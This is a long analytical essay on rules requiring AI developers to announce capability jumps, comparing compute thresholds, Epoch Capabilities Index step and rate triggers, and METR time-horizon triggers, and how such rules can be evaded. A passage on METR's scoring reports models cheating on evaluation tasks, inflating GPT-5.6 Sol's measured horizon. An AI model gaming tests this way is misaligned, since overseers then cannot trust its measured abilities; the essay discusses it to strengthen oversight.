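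The reason is post-training, especially reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then let them cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training together achieve what had previously taken $200 million.

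The 6 × N × D estimate covers only pre-training, so a rule has to include post-training explicitly, as the state laws do. But including it would not have been enough to catch GPT-5, because total training compute fell as well. A separate trigger for post-training might have worked better. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* sets such a limit, at a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. A rule could also count all the compute used to develop a model, including experiments. That total was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But a laboratory's experiments often serve several models, so the project would have a lot of freedom in choosing which model to count them toward.

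A count of training compute also leaves out the compute used at run time. A model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 if the model worked longer on each question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses a similar example and cautions that the amount of training compute that run-time compute can replace may vary from task to task.

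This omission is particularly serious for internal use, because a project can spend far more on an important research question than a customer would pay. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure it describes as imperfect, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. Someone would have to choose the weights, and a model would have no fixed total because its users can always run it with more compute.

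Distillation creates a different problem because the usual compute count includes only the small model's own training, although that model could not exist without the large one it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. The omission may matter less for the leading project's notices, because a smaller copy of a model it has already announced is not a new jump. But the count can be badly misleading for a follower that learns from someone else's model.

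### Steps in effective compute

A step trigger replaces the fixed level with a ratio. The project would have to notify the public whenever its newest model had, say, four times the effective compute of the last one it reported. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference model.

Companies have used such steps to schedule their own safety tests. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), earlier frameworks called for testing at every 2× increase in effective compute at OpenAI, 4× at Anthropic and 6× at Google DeepMind. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, which amounts to ln 15 / ln s steps of size s.

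| Efficiency gain a year | Growth in effective compute | 2× steps a year | 4× steps a year | 6× steps a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6× | 30× | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 16× | 80× | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

These are averages, and a single large model might jump several steps at once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at only about 10× a year, which would mean about 1.7 steps of 4× a year. Still, uncertainty affects steps much less than it affects a fixed level. Using the 16× estimate instead of the 3× one changes the compute needed for an old capability by a factor of 28 after two years, but it raises the number of 4× steps only from two a year to about three.

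A trigger at each 4× step in effective compute would probably have covered GPT-5 as well. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, a capability gain of ΔC corresponds to multiplying effective compute by exp(ΔC / k), where k measures how much capability rises with compute. With their average k of 0.168, the capability gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 corresponds to about a 28× increase in effective compute, or more than two 4× steps.

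The same calculation also shows the main weakness of effective compute, which is that the result depends heavily on the choice of k. The gap would be about 16× with the k from the Llama 2 family and over 100× with the k from Llama 3.1. All of these estimates exceed 4×, but for a smaller gain the choice of k could decide whether the project owed a notice. Anyone who infers effective compute from benchmark scores might as well base the trigger on the scores.

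A project can measure effective compute more directly by training one series of small models with the old recipe and another with the new one, then extending both trends to full size. To check the result, an outsider would need both recipes, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and enough chips to repeat the runs. Even then, the result could be wrong if the new recipe's advantage grows with scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and software have improved together for years, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from each. A project close to a step could therefore defend an estimate on either side of it.

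Effective compute is easier to use inside one organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a single AGI project run by the US government. Its technical teams would report to its leaders every quarter, at each step increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. The teams would know the training recipes, and the leaders could demand to see the calculations. But the reports would go to the project's board, officials, auditors and risk staff. If the public were to rely on the same measure, independent evaluators would need similar access to the recipes and calculations.

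### The argument over compute thresholds

Defenders present compute thresholds as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them the best tool currently available for identifying potentially risky models and triggering further scrutiny. It dismisses the debate over whether capability thresholds are better, because those are meant to supplement compute thresholds. Belfield adds that the burden falls on companies that can bear it. Only a few can afford frontier training runs, once or twice a year, and compliance costs little compared with the run. A small laboratory can tell from its computing bill that the rule does not apply to it.

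*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker, the best-known critic, as writing that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that hard-coded thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Ansari goes further and says it is false that training compute determines capability at the frontier. Belfield himself warned that the case for basing regulation on compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and even a rate of 3× a year seems significant.

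The two sides agree more than this suggests. Ansari still considers thresholds necessary for initially screening models, and *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts that they are not sufficient for regulation. They disagree mainly about how much should depend on compute alone. The critics have the stronger case on when to announce a capability jump, since GPT-5 was a large gain that came with less compute. But no developer has yet reached the frontier without a great deal of compute, which gives the defenders the stronger case on whom to watch.

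### Announcing the run

The best use of a compute trigger is to give notice of a large training run before it starts. The threshold could rise with the project, for instance by being set at three times the compute of its largest run so far. With compute growing 5× a year, that would produce about three notices every two years. Each notice would state the planned compute and the expected end of training, and commit the project to publishing test results by a set date afterwards. Auditors could check the compute against data-centre usage reports of the kind Belfield recommends, without learning anything about the algorithms.

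A notice triggered by computing power should describe the training run without making claims about what the model will be able to do. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A capability gain like GPT-5's would need a separate trigger based on tests.

The advance notice would be especially useful if one project, perhaps belonging to a state, were so far ahead that outsiders couldn't judge its progress from rivals' models. Officials could classify its test results, but hiding the construction of a very large data centre would be harder. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people.

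## Triggers based on benchmark gains

A compute trigger could have missed GPT-5 because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. A trigger based on test scores would have been more likely to catch it, since scores rise whether a gain comes from more chips or from better algorithms. However, a test-score trigger gives a later warning than a compute trigger.

### Levels, steps and rates

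A level trigger requires a project to give notice when its model reaches a stated score, such as 80% on a particular benchmark. Outsiders can follow this easily, but each project has to give notice only once, however far its models later exceed that score.

A step trigger requires a notice when a model beats an earlier one by a stated amount. A rate trigger requires a notice when scores rise faster than they used to. A project that improves at a constant pace will meet a step trigger repeatedly but never a rate trigger.

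A trigger based on the size or speed of a gain needs a scale on which equal gains mean roughly the same thing. Percentage scores on a single benchmark don't provide one, because they barely move while the test is much too hard for a model, then climb quickly, then flatten out when the model has few tasks left to solve.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI to get around this problem. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α that determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty:

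score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Most models had results on only some of these, but the overlaps still allow the benchmarks to be compared. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare A with C.

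Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark as an example, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a model should score 48% at a capability of 145, 72% at 150, 88% at 155 and 96% at 160. A five-point gain in capability therefore raises the expected score by 24 percentage points in the middle of the range but only about 7 near the top. A step trigger of 10 percentage points on this test would be set off by the first gain but not the last.

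Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningful, because Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It scores every other model relative to those two and publishes a 90% interval for each. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

One number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The choice of tests also affects the score, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it twice the weight.

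### A step of eight points

A rule that requires an announcement only when a model beats its developer's previous best by a set number of points can miss a large gain made in smaller steps. Suppose the threshold is 8 points, about the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's version of the index. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's best rose about 41 points, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026. OpenAI would never have had to announce a jump under this rule, because its largest single gain was 7.6 points, when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

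The rule should instead measure gains from the last model the project reported. Starting from GPT-4, this rule would have required notices for o1-mini (September 2024), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) and Astra. GPT-5.2 Pro would have qualified by a hundredth of a point, far less than the uncertainty in its score. If it had fallen just short, GPT-5.3 Codex would have met the trigger eight weeks later. Measurement error can therefore change the date of a notice but can't easily prevent one, because gains keep counting until the project reports them.

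The two scores must also come from the same edition of the index. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. Tech Jacks Solutions reported a score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, ProPakistani reported 160 in June, and the score is now 161.7. Comparing the original 159 with Astra's 167 would show an 8-point gain, although the real difference is about 5.

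### Detecting a faster pace

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration. They fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores over time, using software to find the date at which the slope changed. They counted an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

In tests on simulated scores, where the right answer was known, the method detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace never changed, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

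On the real data, the method dated the change to April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast. A trigger set at 2 times would have narrowly missed it. Epoch AI now calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That ratio of 2.3 would have met the trigger. Both ways of drawing the trend lines are reasonable, and a project that didn't want to give notice would choose the first.

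### Jumps measured in time

A gain can also be expressed as the time it would have taken at the earlier pace. The research group AI Impacts used this approach to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the worked example is a trend that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so that one would expect 610 today. If an invention takes it to 700 instead, the extra 90 units represent 45 years of progress, and the invention is 45 years early. In general:

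time ahead of schedule = gain / baseline rate − time taken

AI Impacts' categories are much too coarse for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and AI Impacts (2015) estimates that argon flashes advanced the brightness of artificial light by about 1,000 years. A jump of even one year would be remarkable for an AI project. But time is a good unit for a public notice, since "seven months ahead of schedule" means more to most readers than "16 points".

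AI Impacts chose the earlier rate of progress separately for each point in a trend. If progress had been flat until 1967 and steep afterwards, the researchers might compare a 1992 jump only with the steep part. This makes sense for a historian who wants to isolate a single invention, but it would let an AI project include each acceleration in the baseline for the next one.

### A trigger at five times the usual pace

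The most fully specified rate trigger comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They designed it as a common threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, at which companies would have to strengthen their safety measures, but it could equally require a notice. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the ECI scores of a company's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than everything the company had released before.
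2. Fit a straight line to the company's scores over a fixed past period. Its slope is the baseline rate, r₀.
3. Compare the newest frontier model with the most recent one that came out at least three months earlier. Divide the gain in score by the time between them to get the current rate, r.
4. The company has crossed the threshold if r / r₀ is at least 5.

Without the three-month minimum, a small gain between two models released a few weeks apart could produce a very high annual rate. When annualized, an error of one point over three months becomes an error of four points a year.

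The fivefold multiplier comes from OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can represent the same amount of extra progress. Three months at five times the usual pace produces 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the usual pace produces two years, so both add a year more than expected. They chose the fivefold version because a model has to be more capable to meet it, so every company should be willing to accept it as a minimum.

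They then applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, reading the scores from the graph in Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they went back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. For the baseline they used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between early 2024 and early 2025:

r₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 days × 365 = 16.4 points a year

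r = (161 − 145) / 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year

r / r₀ = 2.66

Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a gain of 30 points, to a score of 175. Measuring from Opus 4.6 and ignoring the three-month minimum raises the ratio only to 3.29. Reading scores from a graph adds some error, but even if each score were off by a point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would stay between about 2.1 and 3.4.

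A multiplier of 2 would have triggered an announcement throughout that range. The right multiplier depends on what the trigger requires of a company. Anterola and colleagues wanted a threshold that would justify burdensome safety measures, and a high multiplier protects companies from having to take them because of a noisy score. An announcement is much less burdensome. Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was so capable, so a rule that would not have required the company to announce it is too lenient for this purpose.

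By the AI Impacts calculation, Mythos Preview arrived about 7.3 months ahead of schedule. This measure works better than a ratio over short intervals, because a one-point error shifts the result by about 22 days however far apart the models are. Gains can also be added across models. Opus 4.6 gained about 2.7 months on the schedule and Mythos Preview another 4.6. A rule could require a notice when the running total reached six months, without needing a minimum interval.

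The dates used to measure a gain matter almost as much as the scores. Anterola and colleagues prefer to count from the day a model became available inside the company, but would use its release date if that day is unknown. With release dates and a multiplier of 2, Anthropic could have avoided a notice by publishing Mythos Preview's results about 45 days later, even though its staff could have used the model throughout the delay.

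### Why the baseline must be fixed

If a project's pace doubles every year, a rule that compares each year with the one before will always give a ratio of 2, and a fivefold trigger will never fire, however fast the project becomes. The ratio to the original pace is 2 after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on comparing against a fixed period.

A moving baseline has a large effect even over one year. Anthropic later estimated its recent pace at 28.8 points a year. If the baseline had risen to that figure, Mythos Preview's 43.6 points a year would have been only 1.5 times as fast, and even a trigger set at twice the baseline would not have fired.

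A fixed baseline can also make the notices uninformative. If a project permanently settles at more than five times its old pace, every later model will meet the trigger, and the notices will stop conveying anything new. Rule-makers can address this by openly moving the baseline at a scheduled review. A rolling average would move it automatically, so nobody would have to justify the change.

Anterola and colleagues don't specify the period, but they mention 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic once used, and 2024 alone, which OpenAI uses. The choice made little difference to the verdict on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it can determine the verdict for OpenAI.

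### GPT-6 Astra

Five OpenAI models raised the company's best Epoch AI score during 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo in April to o1 in December. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 21.9 points a year. The year was unusually good for OpenAI because it included the first reasoning models.

OpenAI's best score then rose from 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, to 167 for Astra, released 133 days later. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in between, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, so it doesn't count as a frontier model. The rate is 5 / 133 × 365 = 13.7 points a year, or 14.5 with the unrounded score for GPT-5.5 Pro. That is about 0.6 times the 2024 pace, so Astra fell short of a fivefold trigger and came out nearly two months later than it would have at the 2024 pace.

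To meet the trigger, Astra would have had to gain 40 points in those 133 days, almost as much as OpenAI had gained in the three and a half years since GPT-4. The trigger is nearly impossible to meet when its baseline comes from a company's best year.

Other baselines from the same table of scores give very different results:

| Baseline | Points a year | Astra's rate divided by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
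| OpenAI, GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| All developers, models without reasoning | 6 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| All developers, since September 2024 | 14 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, record models of 2024 | 21.9 | 0.6 |

The first baseline would have triggered a notice even with a multiplier of 5, but it is a poor choice. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are so close together that their intervals overlap, and the slope between them could be mostly noise. The longer period from GPT-4 to o1 is more defensible because it includes both the slow stretch and the breakthrough, but Astra would not have met a twofold trigger with that baseline. The rule should name the exact models and dates so that nobody can choose a baseline after seeing the result.

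Yet OpenAI itself called Astra a significant jump in cyber capabilities and rated it Critical, the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. The ECI averages over many abilities, so a large gain in one can leave the overall score close to its trend. A rate trigger on a general index is a reasonable way to detect whether progress as a whole has sped up, but a bad way to detect that a model has become dangerous in one field. A rule that relied on it alone would not have required OpenAI to announce Astra.

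Replacing the ECI with another general index wouldn't necessarily help. When Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that it performed about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On a version of the index revised a few days later, Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A 5-point step trigger would have fired on the revised index but not on the original, even though the model hadn't changed.

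### Fixing the test

The problem is worse with individual benchmarks, because a project can run the same model on the same tasks in many ways. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, the benchmark's makers published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

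The difference came from the harness. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

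| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

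A level trigger at 90% would have fired with OpenAI's adapter but not with the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain was 55.

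A better harness can also produce a jump without a new model. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns and compressing its history tripled its scores. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but Astra's results make a gain of this size believable.

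Before a score can trigger anything, the rule has to fix at least four conditions:

- **The task set.** The project and its evaluators must use the same tasks, preferably ones that the model could not have seen in training. On one cyber benchmark, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% when the test's makers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- **The harness.** The rule should require two results. A common harness that stays the same from one model to the next shows how much the model has improved, and the project's own best harness shows what its staff can actually do with the system. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.
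- **The spending limit.** A limit of $20,000 would have excluded every one of Astra's runs in the Standard harness and allowed four of the six in the adapter, including the 99.9% run. Since more reasoning sometimes made a run cheaper, the rule has to specify the effort setting as well as the money.
- **The number of attempts.** Willison relays a score of 99.2% for Astra on a test of analysing software, but that counts any task solved within four attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeded 70% of the time would do equally well.

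A step or rate trigger requires testing both models under the same conditions. If the evaluators improve the harness, they should rerun the old model with it, or the project may have to announce a gain that came from the harness rather than the model. Conversely, a project that tests its new model less carefully than its old one will report a smaller jump than it made.

The two scores provide different information for a notice. The lower one allows fair comparisons, but that alone does not make it the true score.

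A capability notice is meant to reveal internal use, and the 99.9% run better indicates what people inside OpenAI could do with Astra that day.

### When only the project can see the scores

Outsiders can calculate all these gains for released models, but a released model may be a poor guide to the best one inside the company. Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. That is 22 points a year, or 1.4 times the company's pace between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's own scores for Mythos Preview had already given a ratio of 2.66 in April. The two versions of the index use different benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference, but anyone relying on the public scores would not have seen the pace double.

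If one project were so far ahead that its own past scores were the only useful baseline, an outside evaluator would have to check those scores and rerun a few of the older models. A state project could classify its results, so the rule would have to require it to publish at least the baseline and the size of the gain, even if the tasks stayed secret.

A trigger based on the index could also miss a very large jump. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that got nearly everything right would have no ECI score. The rule should therefore require a notice whenever a project's new model is too strong for the index to measure.

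## Triggers based on the length of tasks a system can complete

A time horizon is easier to explain to people outside the field than an eight-point gain on the ECI, because it expresses a model's ability as the time a skilled person would need for the same tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of time horizons as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. A rule could require a project to give notice when its best model reaches 40 hours, a normal working week.

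### How METR obtains a horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The page where it posts its results, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates, mostly from experts.
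3. The model attempts each task six times, in a harness that METR has chosen using a separate, smaller set of tasks.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and decide how to score them.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon works out as h / 4^(1/b).

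GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those horizons give a b of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 78% of half-hour tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks.

### What "a week of skilled work" means

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so someone familiar with the code might need far less than 40 hours.

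The measured time horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so an announcement rule has to specify which tasks it uses.

Horizons are much shorter on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve through those two rates gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His benchmark-based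 estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed them on a small, biased sample of people. This is a serious objection to telling the public that a model can do "a week of skilled work", but a weaker one to using the horizon as a trigger, which mainly has to detect large gains. The notice could instead say that the model completes half of a named set of software tasks that take a newcomer about a week.

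### A trigger at 40 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes log₂(40 / 16) = 1.32 doublings.

METR's estimate of how quickly task length doubles depends on which models it includes in the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, but 89 days for those since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart later showed a doubling about every four months. METR published a new edition on 20 November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives its doubling time as 3.6 months, citing The Information's coverage.

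The table also gives the wait if the rule requires 80% success. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which is 3.32 doublings short of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Days until 40 hours at 50% success | Days until 40 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 118 | 296 |
| 3.6 months | 145 | 364 |
| 4 months | 161 | 404 |
| 196 days | 259 | 651 |

If we count from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the 50% trigger would fire on 3 August, 30 August, 15 September or 22 December, depending on the estimate. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, can complete tasks about a working week long, so the estimates of 30 August and 15 September came closest.

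Someone writing the rule at the start of 2026 would probably have expected it to be triggered later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls that her January forecast of task length for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

### Which number has to reach 40

METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which includes 40 hours. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model had already passed 40 hours was a little under 10%.

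A cautious rule might require a notice once the top of the interval reaches 40 hours. Mythos Preview would have met that trigger, but so would the weaker Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper limit was higher than Mythos Preview's because its estimate was less certain.

If the project waited for the bottom of the interval to reach 40 hours, it would give notice too late. If the interval had the same proportions as Mythos Preview's, the central estimate would be about 75 hours by then. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, the notice would come about 100 days after the central estimate reached 40 hours. The central estimate is the best of the three triggers, provided the notice also gives the interval.

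Cheating can change the result even more. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Two of these three results would set off a 40-hour trigger. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress at the November pace.

When a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The evaluators should therefore close the loophole and run the task again. If they can't do so before the deadline, the project should publish the model's score under each way of counting the cheating runs, and give notice if any of these scores passes 40 hours. The public would have good reason to hear about a model that cheats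 often enough to change its score this much.

METR's corrections can also move a model across the threshold. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in regularization, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models (METR, 2026). A 20% correction would reduce a model's horizon from 45 hours to 36, perhaps after its developer had already given notice. Under the rule, a later correction should therefore change the published figure but not cancel the notice.

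### Too few long tasks

These problems get worse at the longest task lengths. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 8 hours or more, and only 5 take 16 hours or more. METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

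A 40-hour trigger therefore needs plenty of tasks that take longer than 40 hours, and timing people on them is expensive. If METR had three people attempt each of thirty 80-hour tasks, the attempts would take 180 working weeks in total. Asking experts to guess the times is cheaper, and Cotra says that METR's long tasks are more likely than its short ones to have guessed times.

### 50% or 80% success

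On METR's tasks, the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate mostly affects when the trigger fires, because METR finds very similar trends for both. GPT-5, for example, improved on the previous record by about a quarter on each measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

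The 50% and 80% horizons may diverge on real work. OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Curves fitted to these figures imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to over two hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, though the October one agrees with Naam's adjusted estimate. If the pattern is real, a project's agents could get much better at hard tasks while remaining unreliable at easy ones, and a trigger based on the 80% horizon would mostly miss the improvement.

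The 50% horizon is the better trigger for a public notice, because a project's researchers can run a model several times and keep the attempt that works. The notice should also include the 80% horizon, which is more relevant to how far staff can leave the model to work unchecked.

### A level or a number of doublings

A rule could require notice each time a project's best horizon has doubled, or quadrupled, since the last model it reported, instead of when it reaches a fixed level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) provides the best argument for this version. He reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon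 of 40 hours could then be 17 or 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length could still distort that ratio. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too, but he lacks the data to test this.

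Some doublings of task length are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this affects comparisons with the past more than a rule written today.

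Random error is a bigger concern. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, so a trigger set at one doubling would have fired after two and a half months. But the low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was 5.3 hours, which would be almost no gain. A fourfold step is safer against this kind of error. At the November pace, it would produce about 1.7 notices a year, compared with 3.3 for a twofold step.

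### Models that METR has not measured

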